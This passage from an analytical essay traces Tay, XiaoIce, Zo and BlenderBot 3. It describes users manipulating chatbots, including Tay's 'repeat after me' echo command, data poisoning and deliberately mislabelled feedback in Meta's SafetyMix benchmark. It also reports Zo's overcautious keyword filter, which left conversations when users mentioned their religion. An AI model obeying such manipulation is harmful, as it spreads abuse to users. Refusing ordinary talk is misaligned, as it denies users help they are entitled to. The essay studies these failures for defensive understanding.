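XiaoIce's developers also filtered the pairs, keeping only replies that suited its character, a reliable and sympathetic 18-year-old girl, and removing inappropriate content and spelling mistakes. However, the filter in the paper used software for analysing emotions and intentions that Microsoft released in July 2018. Tay could not have had that version of the filter, and XiaoIce may have had a weaker one in 2016.

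Tay probably worked in a similar way, because Microsoft's Bing business helped develop it and Merity's duplicate looks like a reply from a database. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay early on, called it "a search engine". Nobody has verified the commenter's identity, so the comment is weak evidence.

If the inference is right, Tay's data is more likely to have been contaminated before launch. XiaoIce had 22 months of its own conversations to draw on by then, but Tay had none with the public, so it would have depended on other people's posts and lines written by its staff. Whether Tay also absorbed what users typed would depend on how soon new conversations entered the database. Zhou and colleagues describe collecting, filtering and indexing pairs before XiaoIce searches them. If Tay's developers did this once a day or less often, nothing one user typed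 could have reached another through the database before Tay went offline, 16 hours after launch. If they added new pairs continuously, it could have happened within minutes.

### Why XiaoIce fared better, and when it didn't

In his apology for Tay, Peter Lee wrote that some 40 million people were using XiaoIce in China. Two weeks earlier, Vanian (2016) had reported in *How a Microsoft Research Project Captured the Hearts of Millions* that XiaoIce had 40 million followers on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and that 15 million of them chatted with it. In November, Fortune (2016) still reported more than 40 million users. Some reports turned the figure into 40 million conversations, which is far too low, since Wang had already put the number at more than 10 billion.

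XiaoIce had no scandal like Tay's in its first two years. Santa Clara University's *Tay and Xiaoice have much to tell us* quotes an explanation by Peter Bright, a journalist at Ars Technica. He suggested that Chinese censorship protected the bot, both because censors delete forbidden messages and because users hold back for fear of losing their accounts. He wrote that nobody could teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre because the messages would disappear. Bright offered this as an intuition, and he thought Microsoft's researchers were probably still trying to work out the reason.

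Censorship may well have kept people from discussing Tiananmen with XiaoIce, but it didn't keep them from insulting it. A Chinese newspaper journalist who interviewed XiaoIce in 2014 asked why it didn't get mad when so many people insulted it. Differences in how people used the two bots may have mattered more. Wang wrote that most conversations with XiaoIce were about private matters, and that they peaked near midnight, when people can feel lonely. Tay replied publicly on Twitter, so if someone got it to praise Hitler, other users could see it immediately. XiaoIce's developers had also had nearly two years to find problems by the time Microsoft launched Tay. No one has tested how much each factor contributed.

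XiaoIce did get into trouble later. In August 2017, Reuters' *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas* reported that two bots on the messaging service QQ had gone offline after giving unwelcome answers to users' questions. One was XiaoBing, as XiaoIce is called in Chinese. It had said that its dream was to go to the United States. QQ's owner, Tencent, pulled it from the service, according to Coco Liu's *My China Dream is moving to the United States*. As with Tay, we can't tell from the answer alone whether it came from a user, an old forum post or a line the staff had written.

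WeChat, China's leading social app, removed XiaoIce in 2019, according to Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China's Lonely Men*. One user in the article complained that the bot kept sending pictures of scantily clad women. Li Di, head of the company that now ran XiaoIce, said the developers had responded with "an enormous filter system", which kept the bot away from certain subjects, particularly sex and politics, and made it "dumber". Many long-term users felt betrayed and told Sixth Tone that the change had harmed their relationships with the bot.

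## Could Microsoft have foreseen it, and what did it change?

In his apology for Tay, Peter Lee took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", but he also called the episode a coordinated attack on a specific vulnerability. That description makes the mistake sound narrow, like one even a careful company could have made. Critics replied that Microsoft had had plenty of warning. They were right about the abuse, and Microsoft should also have caught the problem with the echo command. It is harder to say whether Microsoft should have expected users to change what Tay told other people, because nobody outside the company knows whether users did change it.

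### What developers knew by March 2016

Developers had known for years that people abuse chatbots. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) cites a 2001 study which found that people tended to dominate chatbots, be rude to them and assume they were stupid. Users of the chatbot SimSimi had also taught it to swear. In TechRepublic's *Why Microsoft's 'Tay' AI bot went wrong* (2016), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer security researcher at the University of Louisville, said that IBM's question-answering system Watson had started swearing after it learned the Urban Dictionary, an online dictionary of slang.

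Researchers had also studied data poisoning for about a decade. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, dates the earliest poisoning attacks to between 2006 and 2010. In one of them, attackers put words from ordinary emails into spam. A filter trained on this spam learned to associate those words with junk mail and began blocking legitimate messages. The survey also presents Tay as a real case of poisoning, although nobody outside Microsoft had the records to establish that.

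A tester could have discovered the danger in the echo command without this research, simply by typing "repeat after me" and then a slur. Either no tester tried this, or one did and didn't think the result mattered. Running the repeated text through Tay's filters would presumably have stopped at least the crudest tweets.

Microsoft also chose the platform. Sinders, a critic whom Neff and Nagy quote, called it bad design to put a bot that could be "taught to be racist" on a site with a long history of harassment. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson was more forgiving. In *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016), she wrote that Microsoft "certainly should have known better", because other developers already met a higher standard, but she credited the company with owning its mistake. She contrasted Microsoft with Tony Veale, a Twitter bot maker who, by her account, had told a conference that anyone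 who held him responsible for his bots didn't understand agency.

### Whether learning software needs special care

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, three scholars of computer ethics, make the fullest case against Microsoft in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017). They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. An ordinary program's code is fixed at release, so someone who knows the code can usually trace and repair a fault. Learning software keeps changing after release, in response to input that no tester has seen. They conclude that its developers can never be confident about how it will behave, and so should expect trouble and prepare for it. In their view, the vulnerability that Lee described as specific to Tay exists in all learning software.

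They made this argument well before Tay. In 2008 they wrote that designers who didn't know what their software would do still share responsibility for harm. In 2011 they said they preferred artificial agents to be "boringly predictable", and that the benefits of letting them modify themselves did not justify the risks.

Miller and colleagues wanted developers to control what a system first learns from. Microsoft could have recruited volunteers who agreed to take part, controlled their conversations with Tay, varied them one at a time and recorded how its replies changed. They also called for review boards like those that approve university research on people, and thought such a board would probably have objected to Tay. Developers would have to tell the board what they did not know about their system, and test and filter it more than ordinary software before releasing it to the public.

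They recommended Candid's approach as a better way to study conversation. Candid was a social media app whose learning software scored users' posts and held back the worst. If the software learned something ugly, it could misjudge a post but could not publish a slur. However, this avoids Microsoft's problem more than it solves it, because Candid's software didn't have to talk to anyone.

Miller and colleagues' argument applies to Tay only if Tay was learning software by their definition, and they relied on press reports and Microsoft's own description to conclude that it was. If Tay drew its replies from a database that Microsoft had assembled before the launch, as XiaoIce's design suggests it may have, its program changed little during its 16 hours online. In that case Microsoft has less of an excuse, because ordinary testing and better data cleaning could have caught most of the problems.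 Either way, the echo command may have been an ordinary programming mistake.

Miller and colleagues also claimed that human monitoring would have kept all of Tay's offensive tweets from the public. That would have required someone to approve each tweet before Tay posted it, which was impractical given the number of tweets. Microsoft could instead have opened Tay to far fewer people at first. Less thorough monitoring would still have helped, since Tay kept posting for about four hours after instructions for the echo command appeared on 4chan. Miller and colleagues wondered whether Microsoft acted because its own staff saw the tweets or because other people complained, and Lee's apology doesn't make clear which.

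### Who answers for what other people taught

Matt Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI regulation, noticed that most headlines blamed the people who had talked to Tay rather than its designers. Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, doubted that Zoë Quinn or Ricky Gervais would sue over a chatbot's tweets. He was more concerned about who would be liable when a system with a more important job, such as an educational tool or an autonomous weapon, learned something harmful from the people around it.

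He saw reasons for not judging designers too harshly. Rules of politeness depend on the situation, differ between cultures and change over time, so nobody can program all of them in advance. Limits that keep a system from learning bad things may also keep it from learning good ones. A notice asking people not to send Tay racist tweets would hardly have stopped people who wanted to send them.

But Scherer found it even harder to put most of the blame on the users. It may be impossible to trace where a system learned something. If its behaviour results from thousands of small contributions, it seems unfair to hold any one contributor liable. Some people may teach a system something bad by accident, or without knowing that it is learning from them. Scherer therefore expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption, but warned that this duty would be hard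 to enforce, because people in different places may build the parts of a system without coordinating, and its workings may be secret.

Scherer believed that Tay began by repeating what trolls said and then learned to say such things by itself, but the public evidence doesn't establish this. His reasons for placing a duty on developers hold either way, but his worry about tracing a remark to its source applies to only some of Tay's tweets. When a user dictated a tweet, the instruction was in the thread, so a court could have identified both the account that wrote the words and the company that built the command. For the reply about Gervais and Hitler, Microsoft is the only known party to blame.

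### A study of how people talked about Tay

Neff and Nagy objected to attributing the outcome to either the users or the machine. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay's actions or personality, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and met to compare their impressions and look for anything they had missed. They give examples of each theme but no counts, so their study doesn't show which view was more common.

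Some people tweeted about Tay as a victim, describing it as naive and blaming Twitter, millennials or humanity for corrupting it. One user asked why Microsoft should apologise, since Tay had only reflected what people find funny. Others saw Tay as a threat and compared it to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy found neither reaction satisfying, because the first gives all the power to people and the second to the technology.

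Gina Neff and Peter Nagy proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for what happens when people and a bot act through each other. What people think a bot is affects what they try to do with it, and the bot's design affects which attempts succeed. For example, Microsoft meant Tay's comments on photographs to attract selfies, but users exploited the feature to get inappropriate remarks about Hitler, which neither they nor the feature would have produced alone.

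As evidence, Neff and Nagy noted that similar code had behaved much better in China as XiaoIce. But Microsoft never published Tay's code, and the two bots also differed in their data and in how people used them. Neff and Nagy said they were not trying to explain how or why Tay became antisocial. The tweets they studied are good evidence of what people believed about Tay, but much weaker evidence of what happened inside it.

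Although users and the bot produced the outcome together, they don't necessarily share the blame equally. Microsoft decided which commands Tay would obey and where to release it, and could have changed either before the launch. Neff and Nagy were wary of the company's emphasis on bad users, which they thought reflected a common belief that people should use technologies only as their designers intended.

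### Zo and the topics it refused to discuss

A common suggestion was that Tay should have avoided certain subjects altogether. The day after the launch, MIT Technology Review quoted the AI commentator Azeem Azhar as saying that Microsoft should have had filters from the start, so that Tay could refuse to respond to words like "Holocaust" or give a canned answer. Such filters would have prevented Tay's reply that the Holocaust was made up. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, worked much as Azhar had suggested.

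When VentureBeat asked in October 2016 whether Tay might come back, Microsoft answered, "We won't back down." Zo appeared on the messaging app Kik in early December. In a short announcement, Microsoft (2016) said it had built Zo on the technology behind XiaoIce and Rinna, its chatbot in Japan, but did not mention Tay or describe any safeguards. Entrepreneur reported that Microsoft had kept Zo on Kik because of what happened to Tay in public on Twitter. However, the announcement said Microsoft planned to bring Zo to Skype and Facebook Messenger, and Zo later appeared on Twitter.

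In BloombergQuint's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*, a reporter asked Zo whether Donald Trump was racist, and it replied that "that kinda language is just not a good look". It also wouldn't discuss Brexit or Black Lives Matter. After it had turned down politics four times, the reporter asked what it wanted to talk about, and it chose the question of who invented the first pickle.

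The problems with this approach became clearer as people used Zo for longer. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, who chatted with it periodically for more than a year, gave examples in Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* (2018). Zo responded sympathetically when she wrote that she sometimes got bullied, and asked what had happened, but when she wrote that she sometimes got bullied for being Muslim, it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It dismissed a remark that a song had played at her bar mitzvah, but responded normally when she mentioned going to church on Sunday. If she persisted with a forbidden subject, Zo left the conversation.

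Zo seems to have reacted to particular words regardless of the rest of the message. A filter like this is easy to build, and it denies trolls some of their favourite subjects. But people also use these words to talk about their own lives, so the filter mostly affected Muslim and Jewish users who had done nothing wrong. Microsoft told Quartz that it used "checks and balances to protect her from exploitation" and was continuing to refine Zo's boundaries. Shortly after Quartz asked for comment, Zo became less abrupt about the words "Jews" and "Arabs". It first tried to change the subject, but still ended up leaving the conversation. Microsoft wouldn't explain why Zo had reacted to "bar mitzvah".

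The restrictions didn't reliably stop Zo from making offensive remarks either. In July 2017, BuzzFeed News got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent" and to give its opinion on the capture of Osama bin Laden, according to an Engadget article quoted in Mind Matters' *The New Politically Correct Chatbot Was Worse?*. Microsoft said it had corrected the errors. According to Entrepreneur, the company claimed there had been no coordinated effort to corrupt Zo like the one it blamed for Tay's behaviour. If so, a chatbot of this kind could make offensive remarks without an organised attack, which makes it more plausible that some of Tay's came from its original data. Zo's remarks could also have come from ordinary users, because it was still learning from the public. A spokesperson told Quartz that Zo learned from its conversations and that the team introduced new capabilities methodically, but didn't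 specify whether a person first checked what Zo had learned. The chatbot company Pandorabots required such a check for anything its bots retained for all users. Microsoft shut Zo down in stages during 2019.

### The changes Microsoft connected to Tay

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, drew the clearest connection between Tay and the company's approach to design. At the London launch of his 2017 book *Hit Refresh*, he said that Tay had "really influenced our design principles", according to Shepherd's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*. He said Microsoft had to take accountability and be able to foresee such attacks, and that it was working on ways to test its AI. His remarks are good evidence that Tay affected how Microsoft's leaders thought, but he didn't identify a principle or test that the company had introduced because of Tay.

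In November 2018, Microsoft (2018) published ten guidelines for chatbot developers. It advised them to guard against abuse and keep bots to their intended purpose, so a bot that takes pizza orders should stay away from race, gender, religion and politics. Lili Cheng, the executive who announced the guidelines, credited the company's experience with Zo and its digital assistant, Cortana, along with advice from customers and partners. She did not mention Tay, although the guidance on abuse and purpose seems relevant to it. She also recommended Microsoft's tools for detecting offensive text and tracing the causes of a bot's errors, but did not discuss whether bots should learn from their users.

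A Microsoft training module, *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms*, goes further, advising developers to avoid controversial topics "as entirely as possible" and saying that a bot on such a subject often shouldn't exist. This resembles the policy Quartz had criticised in Zo, but that doesn't show that Microsoft adopted it because of Tay.

In its security advice for customers of Azure, its cloud computing service, Microsoft calls the attack on Tay "an early example of data poisoning" and says that Tay used its interactions on Twitter to learn and respond. VentureBeat reported in 2016 that Microsoft believed people had corrupted Tay after discovering that its language depended on what it heard. These statements support the view that users changed Tay, but Microsoft defines poisoning broadly in the Azure advice, as tampering with the data that a model uses to produce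 an outcome. A message that makes a bot repeat a slur could meet that definition even if the bot learned nothing from it.

By 2020 other organisations were also worried about poisoning. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), Microsoft security staff interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. Ten organisations chose poisoning as the attack on machine learning that would hurt them most, more than chose any other. The study suggested that this was "perhaps because of the cultural significance of Tay". One financial technology company brought up Tay, saying it feared that an attacker could make its system recommend inappropriate products to customers. But only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to defend against attacks on machine learning.

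## How did BlenderBot 3 collect lessons from the public, and what did it find?

While Microsoft was keeping Zo away from religion and politics, researchers at Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) wanted chatbots that could talk to people about almost anything and improve by doing so. They tried this with the general public in August 2022, using BlenderBot 3. Meta later published many of the conversations, so outsiders can study what people said to it, which they could never do properly with Tay.

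### Why Meta wanted people it did not pay

Researchers usually tested chatbots on crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, who talk to a bot because the task requires it. Organic users, as Meta calls members of the public who use a system for their own reasons, bring up whatever interests them, and some try to make the bot misbehave. Meta AI argued in *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the blog post announcing the bot, that researchers can't predict or simulate every conversation in a research setting.

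Meta's researchers had been moving toward public users for several years. Jason Weston, who worked on BlenderBot 3, had helped build the self-feeding chatbot, which saved its partners' replies and corrections as training examples. Hancock and colleagues measured how often it could pick a person's real reply out of 20 candidates. With 20,000 ordinary training examples, it picked correctly 30.3% of the time, and adding 120,000 examples from its own conversations raised this to 39.7%. When the bot started with all 131,000 ordinary examples, the same addition raised its score only from 44.7% to 46.3%.

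Fresh corrections also helped slightly more than old ones. Hancock and colleagues retrained one bot halfway through collecting 40,000 corrections, and it did 0.4 percentage points better than a bot that collected all 40,000 first, probably because the later corrections dealt with mistakes the retrained bot was still making. They suggested retraining more often, or even updating the bot as corrections came in, but left this for future work.

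Their bot still talked only to crowdworkers. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) replaced them with more than 13,000 players of LIGHT, a free online game set in a medieval fantasy world. In each conversation, a player and a bot played assigned characters and sent six messages each. Another model gave the player stars for replies that suited their character. The researchers trained new bots on only the players' messages, then put those bots into the game to collect more.

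Over three generations, the bots got better at picking a player's actual reply out of 20 candidates, with accuracy rising from 81.6% to 87.6%. The researchers paid for advertisements but not for the conversations, so each message cost about a fifth as much as one from a crowdworker. Training on players' messages also improved the bots more, and reaching the same accuracy with crowdworkers' conversations would have cost more than eight times as much.

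Players talked differently from crowdworkers who had acted out characters in the same world. They used "stab" 8.5 times as often, "smiles" about 13 times as often and "u" 28 times as often, and mentioned harvests and peasants less. Players could leave whenever they liked, and they were more likely to quit after talking to the larger of two bots, even though it made fewer mistakes. Crowdworkers gave the two bots almost the same overall score, although they marked the larger one's messages as repetitive or boring more than twice as often.

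Shuster and colleagues had little reason to worry about their players. When they removed the conversations with the lowest acting scores from the training data, the bot got slightly worse, so even careless players taught it something. A thief in a game can also threaten to steal someone's money without doing any harm. The bots could only choose from stored replies, which the researchers had already checked for offensive language. But BlenderBot 3 would write its own replies about the real world, so nobody could check them all in advance.

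### Which kinds of feedback helped

Before the launch, Meta studied what kind of feedback to ask users for. Xu and colleagues asked 152 crowdworkers what they would like a chatbot to help with and collected 1,108 tasks, such as choosing gravel for a driveway. Crowdworkers then tried the tasks with several bots and gave feedback after every reply. Meta released the resulting 14,000 conversations as a dataset called FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search).

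One of the bots, SeeKeR, had about 3 billion weights and answered in stages. It wrote a search query, picked out a relevant passage from the results, and used it to write a reply. A poor answer could therefore come from a bad query, an irrelevant passage, or a badly written reply. After a crowdworker corrected the faulty stage, the bot continued from the corrected version so that one mistake did not ruin the rest of the conversation.

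Xu and colleagues trained different versions of SeeKeR on different kinds of feedback, then had crowdworkers judge the new bots' replies.

| Feedback used to train SeeKeR | Replies judged good |
|---|---|
| None | 49.3% |
| Free comments on what was wrong | 51.3% |
| Better replies written by the crowdworkers | 52.2% |
| Good/bad ratings, with the best training method | 55.5% |
| Corrections to each stage | 56.7% |
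| Corrections to each stage plus good/bad ratings | 59.1% |

The gain from free comments was small enough to be due to chance, but the other gains were statistically significant. Surprisingly, ratings did better than replies the crowdworkers had written themselves, even though a rating contains much less information. This was largely due to the training method, called Director. For each possible next word in a reply, a Director model predicts how likely the word is to come next and whether a person would approve of the reply it leads to. The software combines the two predictions, so a fluent word that would take the reply in a bad direction is less likely to appear. With a simpler method, which used the ratings to choose among finished replies, SeeKeR reached 53.7%. The ranking also depended on the bot, since written replies helped the older BlenderBot 2 more than ratings did, even with Director.

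Xu and colleagues then collected feedback on the improved bots and trained on that too. The bots improved again, although the researchers measured this only with automatic tests, such as how many words a bot's reply shared with one a person had supplied.

BlenderBot 3 benefited from the same data, even though most of it came from conversations with much smaller bots. Crowdworkers judged 64.8% of its replies good. OPT-175B, the language model it was built on, scored 43.0% when given a few examples to follow. Meta had also trained BlenderBot 3 on other conversations, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the feedback.

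Meta was still, in effect, paying all these people. Xu and colleagues warned that ordinary users might not bother to give detailed corrections, or might stop using a bot that kept asking for them. Some might also teach it misinformation or abuse.

### How BlenderBot 3 handled a message

Meta's technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), describes a model with 175 billion weights, about 58 times as many as BlenderBot 2. Meta started with OPT-175B, which had learned from text that included Reddit discussions. It then trained the model further on conversations and on each stage of answering, as with SeeKeR.

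Before replying to a visitor, BlenderBot 3 could search the web, look through notes it had saved earlier, or both, and then base its reply on what it found. The notes, kept in persistent memory, recorded what the visitor had said about themselves and what the bot had said about its own character. They were meant to make the bot less likely to forget details about the visitor or contradict what it had said about itself. The website let people see these notes, along with any search results behind a particular reply.

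BlenderBot 3 checked the conversation using a list of forbidden keywords and a safety classifier, a separate model that marks messages as safe or unsafe. If these checks flagged a message, the bot changed the subject. Meta AI admitted that avoiding sensitive subjects could make the bot seem off-topic or less engaging, much as users had complained about Zo, but preferred to accept this for the time being. It had also trained the bot to respond politely when someone told it that a reply was offensive.

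Each reply had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under it. Anyone who chose the thumbs-down could give a reason, such as the reply being off-topic, nonsensical or rude, and then explain the problem in their own words. Giving this feedback was much less work than finding a better search query, although corrections of that second kind had been more useful in the FITS experiment.

Meta limited the site to adults in the United States. Visitors had to acknowledge that the bot was for research and entertainment and could say untrue or offensive things. They also had to agree not to deliberately provoke it into offensive statements, though a troll could agree and do it anyway. A checkbox visible throughout the chat let them keep a conversation out of the data Meta would share with researchers. Meta also advertised for users, according to the project's web page, ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3*.

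### "Not updated online"

The full title of Meta's technical report calls BlenderBot 3 "a deployed conversational agent that continually learns to responsibly engage". But according to a footnote, training happens in large batches and "the model is not updated online".

A visitor's false claim could affect that person's conversation, and perhaps a later one through the saved notes, but the next visitor would talk to a model with the same weights. Meta planned to look for unhelpful and malicious feedback before using any of it, and had developed methods for deciding which users to trust.

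One visitor could not teach BlenderBot 3 something that another would hear the same afternoon, but Meta's publicity did not make this very clear. The launch post said the bot was designed to improve "through natural conversations and feedback", and that the more people interacted with it, the more it learned from its experiences. Someone who read only that could easily think the bot changed with every chat. Silicon Republic's *Meta’s new AI chatbot thinks Trump is still US president* (2022) listed "the ability to learn from previous conversations" among the bot's features, which was true of the saved notes and of Meta's long-term plan.

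### The first weekend

Meta warned in its announcement that BlenderBot 3 could still make rude or offensive comments, and reporters easily confirmed this. Four days after the launch, David Meyer (2022) wrote in Fortune that the bot "got offensive pretty much as soon as it was made available".

Many of the complaints concerned antisemitism and the 2020 US election. The bot told a Wall Street Journal reporter that Donald Trump was still president and "always will be", and said it was "not implausible" that Jewish people controlled the economy, according to ITPro Today. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) also reported that the bot used Jewish stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Other replies were merely odd. *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive* (Thorbecke, 2022) reported that the bot told CNN Business it was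 "alive" and "human", watched anime and had an Asian wife. It also gave users conflicting views of Trump, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures.

Reporters also asked BlenderBot 3 about its owner. It called Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "too creepy and manipulative", and told someone else that his company exploited people for money.

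On 8 August Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, replied in a note that the company added to its launch post. She wrote that it was "painful to see some of these offensive responses", but that public demonstrations were important for building robust systems. The site had already collected 70,000 conversations. According to Pineau, a quarter of participants had given feedback, and users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 bot messages as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. The first figure works out to about 290 messages. In a smaller trial before the launch, the figure for rude or inappropriate replies had been 0.16%.

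### Where the offensive replies came from

The reporters were talking to the model that Meta had launched. Users of the website could not have retrained BlenderBot 3 by then, because Meta did not update the model while people were using it, and Pineau wrote that the 70,000 conversations were something "we will use to improve BlenderBot 3". The story was similar enough to Tay's that people might have assumed the public had corrupted another chatbot.

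Meta, unlike Microsoft with Tay, published how it updated its bot, so we can rule out that explanation. The remaining explanations are the material the model learned from before launch, the web pages it found while answering, and what the user had said or the bot had saved about them.

The model's original training text probably explains much of this. Trump was president until January 2021, so older articles and discussions would often have called him "the president". The web also contains plenty of antisemitism and plenty of criticism of Zuckerberg. In The Conversation, a commentator called such answers unsurprising from a neural network trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet. A web search could also have brought in some of the same claims. The site displayed the search results and notes behind a reply, but screenshots could easily leave them out, and it is hard to say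 more about a particular reply without them.

Some users surely led the bot toward the answers they got. But the reporter Jeff Horwitz said that one of his exchanges came from "a fresh browser and a brand new conversation", in a 7 August post included in The Media Leader's *Meta’s new AI chatbot spouts offensive speech* (2022). Notes from his earlier chats are therefore unlikely to have influenced the reply, although his messages in the new conversation could have.

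### What 227,637 conversations contained

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Meta researchers Xu, Ju and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations with the bot that users had agreed to share between the launch and 17 November 2022. Hostile users may have been more or less willing than others to share their conversations, so the sample may not be representative of all conversations with the bot.

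Xu, Ju and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard if not. An average conversation had about 23 messages, so two flags were enough, and one was enough in a conversation with fewer than 20. The label therefore covers some people who swore once or were flagged by mistake, along with people who spent half an hour abusing the bot. The researchers described the cut-off as "relatively arbitrary", but it separated two groups that behaved very differently.

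Crowdworkers judged the quality of about 13,000 messages, roughly half from people and half from the bot. Three crowdworkers judged each message, and the majority decided.

| | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 |
| Messages from people | 1,745,415 | 713,184 |
| People's messages judged good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| People's messages judged inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
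| Bot's messages judged good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Bot's messages judged inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Bot's messages that users flagged as inappropriate | 0.099% | 0.104% |

Adversarial conversations made up 26% of the total and contained 29% of the messages that people wrote. Xu, Ju and colleagues rounded this to 30% of participants, but they had classified conversations, not people, and one persistent troll could have produced many of the adversarial conversations.

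The crowdworkers judged the bot's messages better than its users' in both groups. Even in standard conversations, they judged a quarter of people's messages bad, often because the person had ignored what the bot had just said. The self-feeding chatbot and the bots in LIGHT learned by imitating the people they talked to. If BlenderBot 3 had done the same, it would often have copied messages worse than its own.

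BlenderBot 3 was about four times as likely to be inappropriate in an adversarial conversation as in a standard one. (One passage of the paper gives the adversarial rate as 2.2%, which would change the results little.) Multiplying each rate by the number of bot messages in that group gives about 19,000 inappropriate replies in adversarial conversations and 12,000 in standard ones. Hostile users thus seem to account for most of the bot's bad behaviour, as Xu, Ju and colleagues concluded, but well over a third occurred when users were behaving reasonably well. These totals are rough because the crowdworkers probably found fewer than a hundred inappropriate bot messages in their sample.

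### How much the ratings were worth

The same figures cast doubt on the statistic that Meta had used to defend the bot. Users flagged about 0.1% of its replies as inappropriate, close to the rate that Pineau had reported, but the crowdworkers put the figure at about 1.1%, roughly ten times as high. Only 31% of users gave any feedback, and 81% of conversations contained no thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

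Flags were also a poor guide to which conversations had the most inappropriate replies. Users flagged almost the same share of replies in adversarial conversations as in standard ones, although the crowdworkers found four times as many inappropriate replies in the adversarial ones. Someone trying to get a chatbot to insult Jewish people has little reason to report it when it does. A developer who relied on user reports would therefore be least likely to learn about the bad replies that users had deliberately provoked.

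When people did give feedback, it contained useful information, but also many mistakes or differences of opinion.

| What users did with the bot's message | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Gave it a thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| Gave no feedback | 82.5% |
| Marked it as having some other problem | 70.5% |
| Marked it as nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Marked it as inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Marked it as off-topic | 38.4% |

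A thumbs-up was only slightly more informative than no rating, since most replies were good anyway. A thumbs-down was more informative, but crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with nearly half of the replies that users had marked as inappropriate. Some of those users may have been trying to mislead Meta. Others may have had different standards or known something about the conversation that the crowdworkers missed.

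Ratings in adversarial conversations were not much worse than those in standard ones. Crowdworkers agreed with 80.9% of the thumbs-ups in adversarial conversations, compared with 91.7% in standard ones. They disagreed with half of the inappropriate flags in adversarial conversations and 44% in standard ones. Xu, Ju and colleagues took this to mean that people who abused the bot often still rated it honestly. If so, discarding all of a rude user's feedback would waste good ratings, and developers would need a way to judge a person's ratings separately from their language.

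### How publicity changed the users

In the small trial before the launch, which recruited people through advertisements, far fewer conversations were adversarial, and the safety classifier flagged less. People also talked much less about Meta and divisive political subjects. After the launch, and the news reports and social media posts that followed it, many conversations were about politics, Facebook or Zuckerberg.

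Xu, Ju and colleagues attributed part of the change to the publicity, which seems reasonable, because someone who has just read that a chatbot insults its owner may visit the site to see it happen. But the researchers didn't publish figures for the trial, and people who click on an advertisement may differ in other ways from people who follow a news story. Early visitors also probably had a large influence on the data, since the site had collected 70,000 conversations by 8 August and the analysis covers 227,637 over three and a half months. The two counts may not include the same conversations, however.

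Meta's researchers also thought the design of the website mattered. Players of LIGHT acted as characters and earned a score, and most of them behaved well. BlenderBot 3 was supposed to play a human character too, but the website presented it as a chatbot made by Facebook's parent company, under a banner warning about its faults. In a separate study, they found that giving the bot a friendly face could encourage friendlier conversations.

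Meta doesn't seem to have announced when it closed the demo, and the project's web page still describes the site as live. The site stayed open after 17 November 2022, because the data Meta released include more than 353,000 later conversations. It was still running when the researchers tested BlenderBot 3x, the version they had retrained on conversations from the demo, in 957 conversations with the public.

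## Can a learning system tell helpful users from trolls?

Before Meta could train on what people had typed on the BlenderBot 3 website, it needed a way to leave out the worst of it. A thumbs-up looks the same whether the user liked the reply or wanted the bot to keep insulting people. Along with the bot, Meta's researchers published a study of this problem, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). The study compared several ways of learning from "helpers", who give honest input, while ignoring "trolls", who give careless or malicious input.

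### A test with known trolls

In real conversations nobody knows for certain who is a troll, so it is hard to count a filter's mistakes. Ju and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, SafetyMix, in which they decided who the trolls were. They started with 30,000 messages that crowdworkers had written for an earlier project. Half were ordinary, and the crowdworkers had designed the other half to be hard for a safety classifier, for example by writing abuse without swear words. The researchers assigned about ten messages to each imaginary user and labelled each message safe or unsafe as that kind of user would.

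| User | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | Correct |
| Troll | Ordinary | 80% reversed |
| Master troll | Hard | 80% reversed |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | 80% chosen at random |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and hard | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and hard | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Hard, and always abusive | Always "safe" |

They then trained a small safety classifier on 200 of the labelled messages and tested it on 1,000 ordinary messages with reliable labels. Only 100 of the test messages were unsafe, so they averaged the error rates for safe and unsafe messages. A classifier that called everything safe would therefore have an error rate of 50%.

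In each experiment with trolls, half the users were trolls of a single type. This is a harsh test, because if half the users reverse 80% of their labels, 40% of the training labels are wrong. On the BlenderBot 3 website, only about a quarter of the conversations were adversarial, and many of the people in those conversations still rated the bot honestly.

### Looking for labels that don't fit

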